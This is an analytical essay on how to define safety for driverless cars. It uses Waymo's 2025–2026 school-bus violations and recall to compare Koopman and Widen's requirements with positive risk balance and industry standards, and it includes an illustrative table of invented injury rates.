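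The repair did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one by a Waymo in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This time a person made the crucial mistake, so a repair to the driving software alone might not have prevented it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

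In November 2026 NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal, schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA closed its original investigation in favour of the new inquiry and kept the total count confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

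The repair may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Even if Waymo had then halved the weekly number of violations, by mid-March there would have been about as many after the repair as before it. But halving them would still not be enough, because the recall was meant to remove the fault.

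Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, given how many other drivers passed the bus in Austin, but he gave no violation rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers. Calculating Waymo's rate requires knowing how many times each car encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked for in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

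Even if Peña is right, the cars failed Koopman's requirements on road rules and unrepaired defects. The case is good evidence that a low injury rate isn't enough. It is weaker evidence for the longer list, because NHTSA could investigate under existing American law. NHTSA may also have to investigate similar conduct again, since Rivers reports that one of Waymo's two recalls in late November was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

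### Why Koopman thinks recalls are not enough

NHTSA could act on the school bus violations because they formed a pattern. Koopman thinks absence of unreasonable risk is too weak a requirement because regulators usually apply it only to specific defects. They pursue a recall when steering wheels come off, but not when one model crashes more often than others for no known reason.

He imagines a city where every car is driverless and drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars have quick reactions but miss subtle signs of danger. They have no particular fault to repair, so there is nothing to recall. But the streets could be much more dangerous than they are now, when most drivers are older, and positive risk balance would reveal the problem.

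Engineering standards differ in how much they consider total risk. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, which engineers usually assess one hazard at a time. Koopman and Widen say a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies the same definition of safety to vehicles with incomplete specifications or inadequate technical abilities. The school-bus fault seems closer to the problems ISO 21448 covers, since the cars were following a rule from Waymo in a situation where it didn't apply.

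UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to positive risk balance. It concerns the risk from the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding up the risks from different hazards. It also counts harm to animals and property, so KitKat's death would be a loss under UL 4600 but not under ISO 26262. However, the developer defines "safe" in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A developer can therefore conform to UL 4600 without adopting positive risk balance.

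Koopman and Widen note that companies often assume positive risk balance rules out unreasonable risks, but the school buses suggest otherwise. Favarò had already examined the relationship between the two definitions in a 2021 paper, which *Risk Management Core* (2023) cites. Koopman and Widen address the gap between the definitions by requiring systems to meet both. The gap is smaller in Europe, where the approval rules already cover overall risk and so should exclude the fleet of 18-year-olds.

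Nolte and colleagues think Koopman and Widen overlook definitions of risk that already cover more than physical harm. They would extend "harm" to include damage to anything people value, such as mobility or respect for the law. This would cover many of Koopman and Widen's concerns, but Nolte and colleagues want developers to balance these values against one another. They point out that a car can be so cautious that it stops being useful. Koopman and Widen's list doesn't let developers fall below the minimum for one requirement in order to do better on another.

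### A fleet that passes on total harm and fails on pedestrians

The requirement on risk transfer conflicts most directly with positive risk balance. Koopman imagines wealthy passengers who face no risk in driverless cars, while the risk to pedestrians triples. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads. Tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths, so if nobody else died, total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. But people who couldn't afford to ride would face much more danger so that passengers could face none.

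The table below describes a less extreme fleet, with invented numbers.

| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 150 | 60 | 60% fewer | Pass |
| Cyclists | 10 | 8 | 20% fewer | Pass |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 60 | 50% more | Fail |
| Total | 200 | 128 | 36% fewer | Pass |

The fleet meets positive risk balance, but Koopman and Widen would reject it because of the risk to pedestrians. If the city went back to human drivers, 20 fewer pedestrians would be seriously injured, but 92 more occupants and cyclists would be. A regulator using a single weighted score would reject the fleet only if an injury to a pedestrian counted more than 4.6 times as much as an injury to anyone else (92 ÷ 20). A strict ban on added risk to pedestrians has the same effect as giving their injuries a very high weight, so it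 doesn't avoid the decision about how much those injuries should count.

The regulator would also need a lot of data to notice the failure. After 25 million miles, the fleet would have seriously injured about 32 people, compared with 50 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval, 22 to 45, excludes 50, so the regulator could already tell that the total was lower. But the fleet would have injured about 15 pedestrians against an expected 10, with an interval of 8 to 25, so the increase could be due to chance. More pedestrians would be hurt if the regulator let the fleet operate until the rise was certain, but if it required proof that there was no rise, even a fleet that posed no extra danger to pedestrians might wait years.

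Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. Koopman and Widen list about ten that might need protection, including road workers, children, older people and people with darker skin. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for all ten, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an increase in risk. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The groups overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a regulator would still need to confirm an apparent increase before acting on it.

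Koopman and Widen also suggest a simple rule for individual crashes. Once the software predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not steer towards anyone who wasn't already in danger. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this rule probably won't minimise the number of victims, and that limits on risk transfer arguably reduce how much good driverless cars can do.

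### Who sets the thresholds, and what they cost

Koopman and Widen don't define how large a "substantive" increase in risk is, or what number of negligent acts counts as "vanishingly small", though several of their requirements depend on these terms. Koopman presents his thresholds as examples and wants everyone affected to have a say in the final ones, but he doesn't explain what should happen when they disagree. A group that could be outvoted under a single score can block the whole fleet under separate requirements by insisting on a threshold that no car can meet. An elected government or its regulator would have to decide, as a British minister will have to decide which increases in risk are "disproportionate".

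Several of the requirements are fairly concrete because they rely on traffic law, negligence law, recalls and published standards, which people have long experience of applying. The requirements on risk transfer and total transport risk need new thresholds, and they are also the most likely to keep a fleet with a low overall death rate off the road.

Koopman accepts that meeting all the requirements could mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. He thinks public acceptance will start with meeting them, and that the death rate can improve later. If people would otherwise force a fleet off the road, accepting a smaller benefit at first could save more lives in the long run. But the evidence that people would do this is weak, since Cruise's collapse had as much to do with concealment as with driving. Delay can also lead to more deaths, as Kalra and Groves argued.

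The school-bus violations give some idea of what a company would have to give up if a requirement were strictly enforced. According to Government Technology, the Austin school district complained that a Waymo had driven past a bus "while the student was still in the road" and that the company's updates were not working. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined.

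If regulators had instead stopped the whole fleet for the eight weeks between the first known violation and the completed repair, and people had made the same journeys in ordinary cars, human drivers would have covered about 16 million more miles. Over that distance they would have had about 20 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars by the IIHS figures, or about 50 more by Waymo's own. A pause only on school-bus routes while the buses run, covering perhaps a twentieth of the mileage, would have led to between one and three more injury crashes. Waymo could have met most of the parents' objection with very little loss of safety elsewhere.

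The same approach would help with the hypothetical fleet that endangers pedestrians. A regulator could limit the fleet's speed on streets where many people walk, and ban the fleet only if that failed. Koopman and Widen's rule would then determine when a regulator has to act, without requiring a ban every time.

### Launching before the evidence is complete

Koopman had already offered an answer to the charge of delay in 2020, when he and Michael Wagner proposed a approach called positive trust balance. They would let a company launch when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, even if much uncertainty remains, because developers can't prove a low death rate before launch.

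In exchange, the company would have to test as much as practicable, follow sound engineering practice, and maintain a strong safety culture. It would also have to monitor its cars closely and respond to every incident, including near misses, before people are hurt. Koopman and Wagner think this could allow earlier launches than traditional safety engineering, which assumes that the first vehicle sold will be safe enough without further changes.

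Applied to the longer list, this would mean that at launch a company needs good reason to expect its cars to meet each requirement, and that it needs stronger evidence as they drive. Requirements on conduct need not cause much delay. Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so a regulator with access to the data could learn within weeks whether the cars stop properly for them, long before it could reliably estimate the cars' death rate.

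The weakness of the approach is that a company can use the promise of later repairs as an excuse to launch too early. Koopman and Wagner warn against this. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has a good safety culture, and Cruise showed that a company can withhold a lot from them.

Waymo's own monitoring identified its first known school-bus violation, and its engineers found the cause by the end of October. But Waymo kept its cars running near schools while it worked on the repair, and the violations continued afterwards. This kind of feedback can be relied on only if the public has enough data to check repairs and regulators have the power to restrict cars until a repair has worked. NHTSA has a count of the school-bus incidents, but parents in Austin can't tell how much the repair helped as long as the total stays confidential.
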